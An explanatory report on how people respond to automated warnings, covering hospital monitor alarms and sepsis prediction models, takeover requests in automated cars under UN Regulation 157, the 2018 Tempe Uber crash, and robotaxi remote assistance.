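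Bonafide's team then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, and that the median response took 10.4 minutes. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that a commentary on the study called the delays "astonishing".

They are less surprising given the workload. The monitors raised about 21 alarms per child per hour. A nurse who looked after three such children and spent one minute on each alarm would need 64 minutes of every hour, and would make 235 visits for each one that mattered. Nurses therefore have to ignore some alarms, and the important question is whether they ignore the right ones.

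Nurses at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia mostly prioritized important alarms. The hospital's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports an average response time of seven minutes for all alarms but under one minute for actionable ones. Nurses also responded faster to alarms for lethal rhythms and to children whose alarms they had answered before, which is sensible because false alarm rates can differ greatly between patients. However, the sample included only fifty actionable alarms at one hospital, and an average under a minute could still include a dangerous delay.

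Nurses responded more slowly with each hour of a shift, which does look like fatigue. Better judgment can't easily explain this, because there is no obvious reason why alarms should become less accurate later in a shift. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues, which fits either explanation. They may not yet have learned which alarms to discount, or they may not yet have become numb to them.

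Nurses in Philadelphia responded to alarms more slowly when relatives were at the bedside, perhaps because they expected a parent to call for help. But in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, a study of a neonatal unit, many nurses reported responding faster when parents were in the room.

Alarm fatigue seems to be mostly a reasonable response to low precision, along with some real exhaustion. Telling nurses to be more vigilant would do little about the 235 visits, whereas removing false alarms would help with both causes.

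### Sounding fewer alarms, or sounding them later

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to change the threshold that triggers them. In a randomized trial that Paine and colleagues describe, lowering the oxygen saturation threshold from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients in that group had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen.

Another way to reduce alarms is to delay them. Paine and colleagues report that in the same trial's data, a hypothetical 15-second delay before the oxygen alarm would have cut alarms by a similar amount, because many dips in oxygen correct themselves. Delays would probably help with other alarms too. In the San Francisco data, only one unit monitored the ST segment, a part of the heart signal, and 80% of its ST alarms ended within 30 seconds. The usual criterion for a dangerous ST change requires it to last at least a minute.

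Delaying alarms by 15 seconds slows detection but is meant to speed up the response. The delay is well worthwhile if it removes half of a nurse's alarms and the nurse then answers the rest minutes sooner. The one adverse effect that the analysis identified is a late alarm when a patient's oxygen drops suddenly and severely, where the delay does more harm than good. A hospital could avoid most of that harm by delaying alarms for small dips and sounding them immediately for deep ones.

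### Escalation ladders

Some hospitals also plan for unanswered alarms by using an *escalation ladder*. The alarm first goes to the patient's nurse. If the nurse doesn't acknowledge it within a fixed time, it passes to a second nurse, then to the nurse in charge or an emergency team.

Suppose an unanswered alarm passes to the next person after two minutes, and each person has an 80% chance of answering within their two minutes. With three people, the chance that somebody answers within six minutes is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, if each person's failure to answer is independent of the others'. On a real ward the same emergency often occupies everyone at once, so the true figure would be lower.

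The ladder also passes false alarms upward. With 187 audible alarms per bed per day, 12 beds would send about 450 unanswered alarms a day to the second nurse, or 19 an hour. About 90 of those would go on to the nurse in charge. Both nurses would soon learn to ignore them too. If the hospital used the ladder only for asystole alarms, San Francisco's numbers imply the second nurse would receive about one a day from the same 12 beds, and roughly a third of those would be real. A ladder is therefore practical only for alarms that are already rare and fairly precise.

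There is very little evidence for timed escalation ladders. The closest study Paine and colleagues found was of a pager system that notified nurses after a delay. Alarm rates appeared to fall, but the study reported no statistical test and no safety outcomes.

Hospitals have more experience with escalation systems in which a person decides which alerts to pass on. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* describes one for patients who wear a sensor. A technician in a central office reviews each alert first and dismisses about half. The rest go to a remote intensive care nurse, who can notify the bedside nurse or call the emergency team. This spares the ward many interruptions, but each step adds time and another chance to dismiss a real emergency, so the system suits slow deterioration much better than cardiac arrest.

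### The Advance Alert Monitor

The best-studied system of this kind is the Advance Alert Monitor of Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system works and what happened to patients after the hospitals adopted it.

Every hour, a logistic regression model uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, neurological status, chronic illnesses and length of stay to estimate the risk that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert. At that threshold, the system has a sensitivity of 49% and raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

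The alert goes to a specially trained nurse in a remote office, who reviews the patient's chart and contacts the rapid response nurse at the hospital. The rapid response nurse has no regular patients and so can go to the bedside. After a structured assessment, this nurse contacts the physician. The physician can start a rescue plan, which may include moving the patient to intensive care, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse then checks the chart to make sure these steps were taken.

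AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US agency for health care quality, reports that the rapid response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient and consult the physician, and that nurses comply more than 90% of the time. Three hours would be far too long for a bedside alarm, but it is workable here because the warning comes up to 12 hours ahead, and the remote nurse's follow-up serves the same purpose as a timer that escalates unanswered alerts.

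In Kaiser's pilot at two hospitals, ward clinicians could see the scores on their own screens. For the wider rollout, Kaiser removed the scores from those screens and placed the remote nurses between the system and the ward clinicians (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, 2020). The nurses handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or two a day per hospital, while a single intensive care bed in San Francisco produced about 90 times that many audible alarms a day.

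The arrangement requires 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital, according to AHRQ, which is enough to keep one on duty at all hours. Kaiser can spread the cost of its remote team over 21 hospitals, but Escobar and colleagues acknowledge that many other hospitals could not.

### Did it save lives?

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers calculated afterward which patients at hospitals still without the system would have triggered an alert. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient reached the same threshold but received usual care.

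| Outcome | With the system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of reaching the threshold | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Average stay among survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity of illness and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval, 10% to 22%). Escobar and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 520 deaths a year (range, 209 to 831).

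The staggered schedule makes the result more convincing than one from a simple before-and-after comparison. If hospital care had been improving everywhere, patients at hospitals still waiting for the system would have benefited too, and the analysis could account for that trend. However, only the first three hospitals started in random order, and practical considerations determined the order for the other 16.

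It is even less clear how the system reduced deaths. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant difference in treatments, in how often staff measured vital signs, or in patients' instructions about resuscitation. They also could not establish exactly when clinicians acted or what they did after an alert, and they could not rule out a general change in hospital culture.

The risk of death hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (3% lower, with a confidence interval that included no effect). A broad improvement in care would probably have helped them too, so this result counts against the culture explanation. The software's effect is harder to separate from the effect of staffing, because hospitals with the system had a rapid response nurse free at all hours, and such a nurse might save lives with a much simpler alert.

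Other studies suggest that the response matters at least as much as the prediction. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital that automated a standard early warning score and sent the alerts to ward nurses, who largely ignored them. Deaths and intensive care admissions did not change. In a smaller but randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

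Two studies of systems that automatically sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team reported better results. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, compared 2,139 patients before a British hospital introduced such a system with 2,263 afterward. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or other treatment, and deaths fell from 173 to 147. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, found that resuscitations at a Riyadh hospital fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 patient days. Neither study had a control group over the same period, so other improvements could explain part of the change.

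*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert at Stanford Hospital that goes to the patient's nurse and physician at the same time, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. This removes the remote review and its delay, but ward staff see every false alarm. In an earlier validation, about four in five alerts were false at the cutoff Stanford chose.

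### Sepsis alerts and the value of a quick answer

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is worth predicting because early antibiotics can save lives. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to open a page and record whether they think the patient has sepsis, so their response times can be measured.

According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of them within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Clinicians at one of the hospitals had asked that the software raise an alert only after the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. Like the 15-second delay on a bedside monitor, this delayed alerts but reduced the number of false ones.

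A 2022 study by Adams and colleagues followed 6,877 patients with sepsis. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response, so quick confirmation may not explain why more of the promptly confirmed patients survived. Clinicians probably confirm sepsis faster when it looks typical, and typical cases may be easier to treat. Suppose 100 patients have typical sepsis with a 10% death rate, and 100 have confusing symptoms and a 20% death rate. If clinicians promptly confirm 80 of the typical cases and 40 of the confusing ones, and speed has no effect on survival, about 13% of the promptly confirmed patients would die, compared with 17.5% of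 the others.

- Prompt group: 80 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.20 = 16 deaths among 120 patients, or 13.3%
- Late group: 20 × 0.10 + 60 × 0.20 = 14 deaths among 80 patients, or 17.5%

The prompt group does 4.2 points better, a larger difference than in the real study. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, which would remove some of this effect, but only to the extent that the medical record captures what made a case confusing. Staffing is another likely source of error. Nurses on a ward with enough staff will answer alerts sooner, but they will also notice complications sooner and give drugs on time.

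A randomized trial avoids these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one at a single center in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. The alert brought treatment inside the first hour for about one patient in twelve, a real but modest change in what clinicians did. Most patients would have received antibiotics within the hour anyway.

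### Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that spread to hundreds of US hospitals. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it caught only a third of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results from later tests elsewhere ranged from worse than chance to strong.

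One problem was that the model used clinicians' own actions, such as antibiotic orders, as evidence of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. An alert that comes after the doctor has acted saves no time, however accurate it is. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

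In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each version's cutoff so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

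| System | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged cases with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, 2021 test | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 1, 2026 test | 60% (set by the researchers) | 7% to 14% |
| Epic version 2, 2026 test | 60% (set by the researchers) | 13% to 26% |
| TREWS | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts |

The TREWS figure isn't strictly comparable to the Epic figures, because it depends on the judgment of clinicians who had just seen the alert, while the Epic tests used fixed clinical criteria. Still, the new Epic model is clearly better than the old one. Its correct flags typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the health system, so it can give useful warning.

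The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a hospital that treated every score above the cutoff as an alert would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. The cutoff that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could easily miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

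By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organizations still used the original. The 2026 study did not measure whether the better model changed treatment or saved lives.

### CONCERN, a warning based on nurses' worries

The old Epic model depended on clinicians' suspicion, which was a flaw because its alerts gave doctors information they already suspected. The CONCERN early warning system deliberately uses nurses' suspicions, but it alerts colleagues who may not know about them.

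Nurses who worry about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more comments in the record, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that other staff rarely look at these comments. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a number in red or clip a colored note to the front, but electronic records offer nothing as visible. The CONCERN system looks for patterns in nurses' entries that predict deterioration and shows the risk to the whole team. It is therefore meant to close a gap between two people, a nurse who is already concerned and a physician who can change the treatment.

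The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, described a year-long, cluster-randomized test at two sites, in which whole groups of patients received either the system or usual care. The aim was to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, readmissions and unplanned transfers to intensive care. Rossetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that the risk of death was about a third lower with CONCERN and stays were shorter, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose.

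The increase in transfers counts as a failure to meet one of the trial's aims, but it may also be how the system helped, if physicians moved patients to intensive care sooner than they otherwise would have. Kaiser's system was associated with fewer intensive care admissions, so the transfer rate alone is a poor measure of whether an early warning works. Random assignment makes the CONCERN result stronger evidence than the Kaiser or TREWS results, although a reduction this large deserves a second trial before other hospitals rely on it.

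### When clinicians trust the system too much

Most of these hospital studies focus on staff who ignore alerts, but staff can also trust automated advice too much, a problem called automation bias. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier, wrong AI predictions led practicing clinicians to make worse treatment decisions. Sepsis alerts may be somewhat less prone to this problem, because clinicians using TREWS rejected more than half of the alerts they evaluated and so were evidently not approving them by habit.

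The absence of an alert may be the greater danger, because a nurse could take it to mean that the patient is safe. In the same experiment, clinicians missed more needed treatments even when the AI made no prediction. Half of the patients who deteriorate at Kaiser's hospitals do so without an alert. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available and before Epic's new model can give a reliable score.

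Kaiser hides the scores from ward staff to prevent alarm fatigue, which also gives some protection against false reassurance, because nurses never see a low score. Staff may still come to expect a call from the remote nurse whenever a patient is in trouble, and be reassured when none comes. Kaiser's rapid response nurses also make rounds of high-risk patients without waiting for an alert, so they may find some of the patients the software missed.

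## Cars that ask the driver to take over

The driver of an automated car may have only seconds to respond to a takeover request, whereas a hospital nurse may have minutes to answer an alarm. The driver is already in the driver's seat, so the delay depends on how quickly they can stop doing something else and understand the traffic.

The engineering society SAE International sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also monitors the road, and the driver may look away, for example to watch a video, but must still respond to a takeover request.

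### The UN rule, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do before, during and after asking the driver to take over. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

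When an event is known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For events not known in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck, the request must come as soon as the car detects them. A technical failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation also triggers an immediate request.

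The car must also issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It monitors for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a separate warning. If the driver doesn't react suitably within 15 seconds of that warning, the car must issue a takeover request.

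The request then proceeds as follows:

- **At 0 seconds:** The car displays a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. Videos and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but normally it must not stop yet.
- **By 4 seconds:** The warning must become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a signal that the driver can feel.
- **At 10 seconds or later:** If the driver still hasn't taken over, the minimal risk maneuver begins. The hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a moment to get the driver's attention.
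- **After the stop:** The system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The driver can't use the system again until the next time they start the car.

Severe failures are an exception. If the car loses power, its brakes fail or a tire suddenly loses pressure, it may begin the maneuver immediately and brake harder, because it may not be able to drive safely for the ten seconds it would otherwise wait.

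### How far the car travels

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 meters every second. If the driver doesn't respond and the car waits the minimum ten seconds, the distances are:

- Waiting for the driver: 36.1 × 10 ≈ 361 meters
- Braking to a stop: v² / (2a) = 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 163 meters
- Total: about 524 meters, in 19 seconds

A car traveling at 130 km/h has to ask the driver to take over more than half a kilometer before it reaches its exit. At 60 km/h, the total distance needed is about 201 meters.

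The car often can't give the driver ten seconds' notice of an obstacle. If it is traveling at 130 km/h and first detects a fallen load 200 meters away, it will reach the load in 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at every speed at which the system operates, and to keep avoiding collisions while it waits for the driver. In this example, braking at 4 m/s² from 200 meters away would stop the car 37 meters before the load.

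This is unusually good interim behavior, because the driver doesn't need to respond in time to prevent the crash. It also makes slower detection of an unresponsive driver tolerable. If a driver falls asleep, the first warning can take up to 30 seconds, the takeover request another 15, and the start of braking 10 more. At 130 km/h, the car would travel almost two kilometers in those 55 seconds. The remaining weakness is the stop itself, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to others.

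### How long drivers take

Early experiments tested much shorter warnings. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h. The experimenters told them the system was flawless and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car issued a takeover request just as the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed an accident blocking the lane.

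Half of the drivers received the request five seconds before they would have hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half received it seven seconds before. A comparison group drove the same route manually and got no warning. The analysis covers 28 drivers with automation and 13 without.

| | 5 seconds available | 7 seconds available |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking, after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
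| First deliberate steering, after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who had seven seconds to take over from automation waited at least one second longer before acting than those who had five. They still maneuvered about three times as hard as manual drivers with seven seconds, and the difference in acceleration between the two takeover groups was not statistically significant. Manual drivers with five seconds handled the situation more smoothly than takeover drivers with seven, which suggests that knowing the surrounding traffic helped more than two extra seconds of warning.

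Fewer than half of the drivers who changed lanes after automated driving looked over their shoulder first. The next lane was always empty, so nobody hit another car, but on a real road some of them might have hit one. The participants were few and mostly young, and they worked for a carmaker, so the exact times may not apply to other drivers.

Takeover times vary far more when there is no emergency. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton observed 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) in normal motorway conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those busy with another task took longer, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Eriksson warned that a seven-second lead time could make drivers swerve or brake harshly when there was no need to hurry.

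Under the UN rule, a car travelling at 113 km/h could begin to brake ten seconds after the takeover request and stop about eight seconds later, almost eight seconds before the slowest of these drivers took over. The comparison is somewhat unfair because, according to *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation*, the drivers had no time limit. A stronger warning and the feeling of the car braking would probably have made some of them respond sooner.

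### What lengthens the takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues made the largest comparison of this research in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). They collected 520 average or median takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of which used simulators. They compared conditions within experiments, then looked for patterns between experiments, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model.

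All three analyses found that drivers took longer to take over when they held a device such as a phone or did another visual task. They were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. The benefit of sound and vibration supports the UN rule's ban on purely visual requests, since a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a dashboard light.

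Urgency makes takeover times harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers given three seconds to take over took 1.14 seconds on average, while those given seven took 3.04. In another experiment, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Drivers who know they have time use some of it, so a long takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have acted sooner, and a short one may be a rushed reaction.

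### Why an average makes a poor time limit

Most drivers take over fairly quickly, but a few take much longer, which pulls the mean time above the median. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean in takeover experiments was about 1.123 times the median. Across their 520 results, the overall mean was 2.72 seconds.

Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, with this mean and this ratio of mean to median. The spread σ of the logarithm follows from the ratio:

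mean / median = e^(σ²/2), so σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

The share of drivers who have not taken over by a given time is then:

| Time allowed | Drivers still not in control |
|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds, the mean | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 6.6% |
| 7 seconds | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | 0.16% |

A time limit equal to the average takeover time would be too short for four drivers in ten. Even ten seconds would be too short for about 1,600 of every million requests, so a car still needs a way to stop without its driver. The share on real roads could be much higher, because volunteers in a simulator are awake, expect something to happen and are rarely eating.

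In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) also note that the figures in their meta-analysis are group averages, and that individual drivers could have taken far longer to take control. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution. An average hides the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

### Hands on the wheel and knowledge of the road

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, distinguishes physical readiness, such as putting hands on the wheel, from the first deliberate steering or braking. Studies it covers found that the time to reach physical readiness changes little across situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the first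 deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

Even a driver who makes a deliberate input may not have effective control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. Other researchers found situations in which drivers could hardly ever regain stable control, and recommended that the car stop automatically in those situations instead of issuing a takeover request. The handoff gap ends when the driver can handle the situation, which may be several seconds after the car registers a takeover.

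The UN rule partly checks this. When a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if it also detects that the driver is attentive, which it can judge from the direction of the driver's gaze or head. But a camera can only show where the driver is looking, not whether they have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. A driver who actively steers can also take control without this check.

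A longer warning gives the driver more time to look around. Liang and colleagues compared experiments whose recommended time limits ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these limits allowed 2.65 seconds for the first deliberate input and another six seconds to deal with the situation, a total fairly close to the UN's ten seconds. But if a warning comes too early, drivers may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm, much as nurses learn to take monitor alarms less seriously. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that cars predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning, although researchers have yet to establish how much extra time to add.

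It is also uncertain how well simulator results carry over to real roads. The same review cites 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with average times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These times are probably short because the test drivers were already watching the road.

Real cars can give drivers less warning than simulators do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* (2025) tested two vehicles in situations that their automation could not handle. In the lane-drift tests, one vehicle asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both detected the problem too late for almost any driver to respond.

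### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene in an emergency, unlike the driver of a Level 3 car, who can look away.

The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents.

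| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar first detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses its response for one second |
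| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors tracked the pedestrian for 4.4 seconds, most of the available time, before the software predicted a collision. Whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it kept detecting something beside the car's path without predicting that she would walk into it.

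Uber had deliberately added the one-second pause that followed. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking very abruptly, the software waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The 15-second delay for hospital oxygen alarms has a similar purpose, but here the pause took up five-sixths of the remaining time.

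The operator was supposed to act during the one-second pause, but Uber's software did not alert her when it began. If she had missed the hazard, the car would not warn her until the pause ended, which in this crash was 0.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the software did not brake hard. It was designed to use maximum braking only if this would prevent a collision entirely, and otherwise to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. That design is hard to defend, because a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

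Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. When the software predicted it, the car was about 22 meters from the pedestrian. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph. If the software had alerted the operator at that moment, the operator would have had to react almost instantly, because the car needed about 21 meters to stop even with the strongest braking the road allowed.

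Volvo had equipped the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could have acted earlier, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its systems active. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have acted at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

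Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British research group, also found that a standard car of the same model avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it. Uber had turned off a system that could brake by itself and left the braking to a person. After the crash, the company changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo systems could stay on, and phased out the pause.

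### Why the operator was not watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she kept the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

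The agency also held Uber's poor safety practices partly responsible, because her distraction was a foreseeable result of the job. It uses the term *automation complacency* for inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, but it can set in before the system has given any advice to follow. The more reliable the system, the less often people have to intervene, and the worse they become at noticing the rare failure. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

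Uber had reason to expect distracted operators. It only occasionally checked the videos from inside its cars, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it still found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. About five months before the crash, it also went from two operators per car to one. A second operator might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the first one watching a television show.

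About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This suggests that she could respond to a clear request even though she was a poor continuous monitor. But one response can't show how she would have reacted in an emergency, and she may have been watching the road at the time. If the software had alerted her when the radar first detected the pedestrian, and she had again taken three seconds, the car would have had about 50 meters left, more than twice its stopping distance.

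An alert for every object the software couldn't classify would probably have caused far too many false alarms. Better detection, automatic braking and an attentive operator were more practical protections. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera that alerted them and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Level 3 in late 2026

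Carmakers are moving away from conditional automation (Level 3), at least for the moment. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes and BMW were giving it up for now, while driver assistance systems took on more tasks. The legal framework remains in place. The United Nations lists 57 parties to Regulation No. 157, and a separate UN regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which it treats as Level 2.

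Mercedes plans to introduce hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on German motorways at the end of 2026, according to *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026). The company says drivers must always be ready to take over. A second system, due in the first half of 2027, will handle turns, traffic lights and dense city traffic.

These Level 2 systems can do more of the driving than the early Level 3 cars, which could only keep to their lane in slow motorway traffic, but they give the driver less protection. A Level 3 car must handle the driving until the driver is back in control. With Level 2, the driver must notice a problem even if no warning comes, which Uber's operator in Tempe failed to do. As the systems improve, drivers will need to intervene less often and will probably find it harder to keep watching. The Tempe operator looked down for five seconds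 before the crash, and a car at 130 km/h travels 181 meters in that time.

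## Robotaxis that stop and call remote staff

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When its software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant in an office that may be thousands of miles away. The assistant gives advice, but the car keeps control of its steering and brakes, so the handoff gap ends when a usable answer arrives. Until then, the car has to keep driving, wait where it is, or find somewhere to stop.

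### How a car asks for help

Waymo, part of Alphabet, is the leading US robotaxi company. Its *Fleet response* (2024) compares a car's request for remote help to phoning a friend. When a car reaches a confusing construction zone, for example, a remote assistant may answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that the car usually finds a solution before the assistant replies.

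Much of what is public about these operations comes from companies' replies to US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven of them in February 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers its call. Tesla allows remote staff to take over a stopped car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo replied that it had a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

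About 70 Waymo assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines. Only US staff handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

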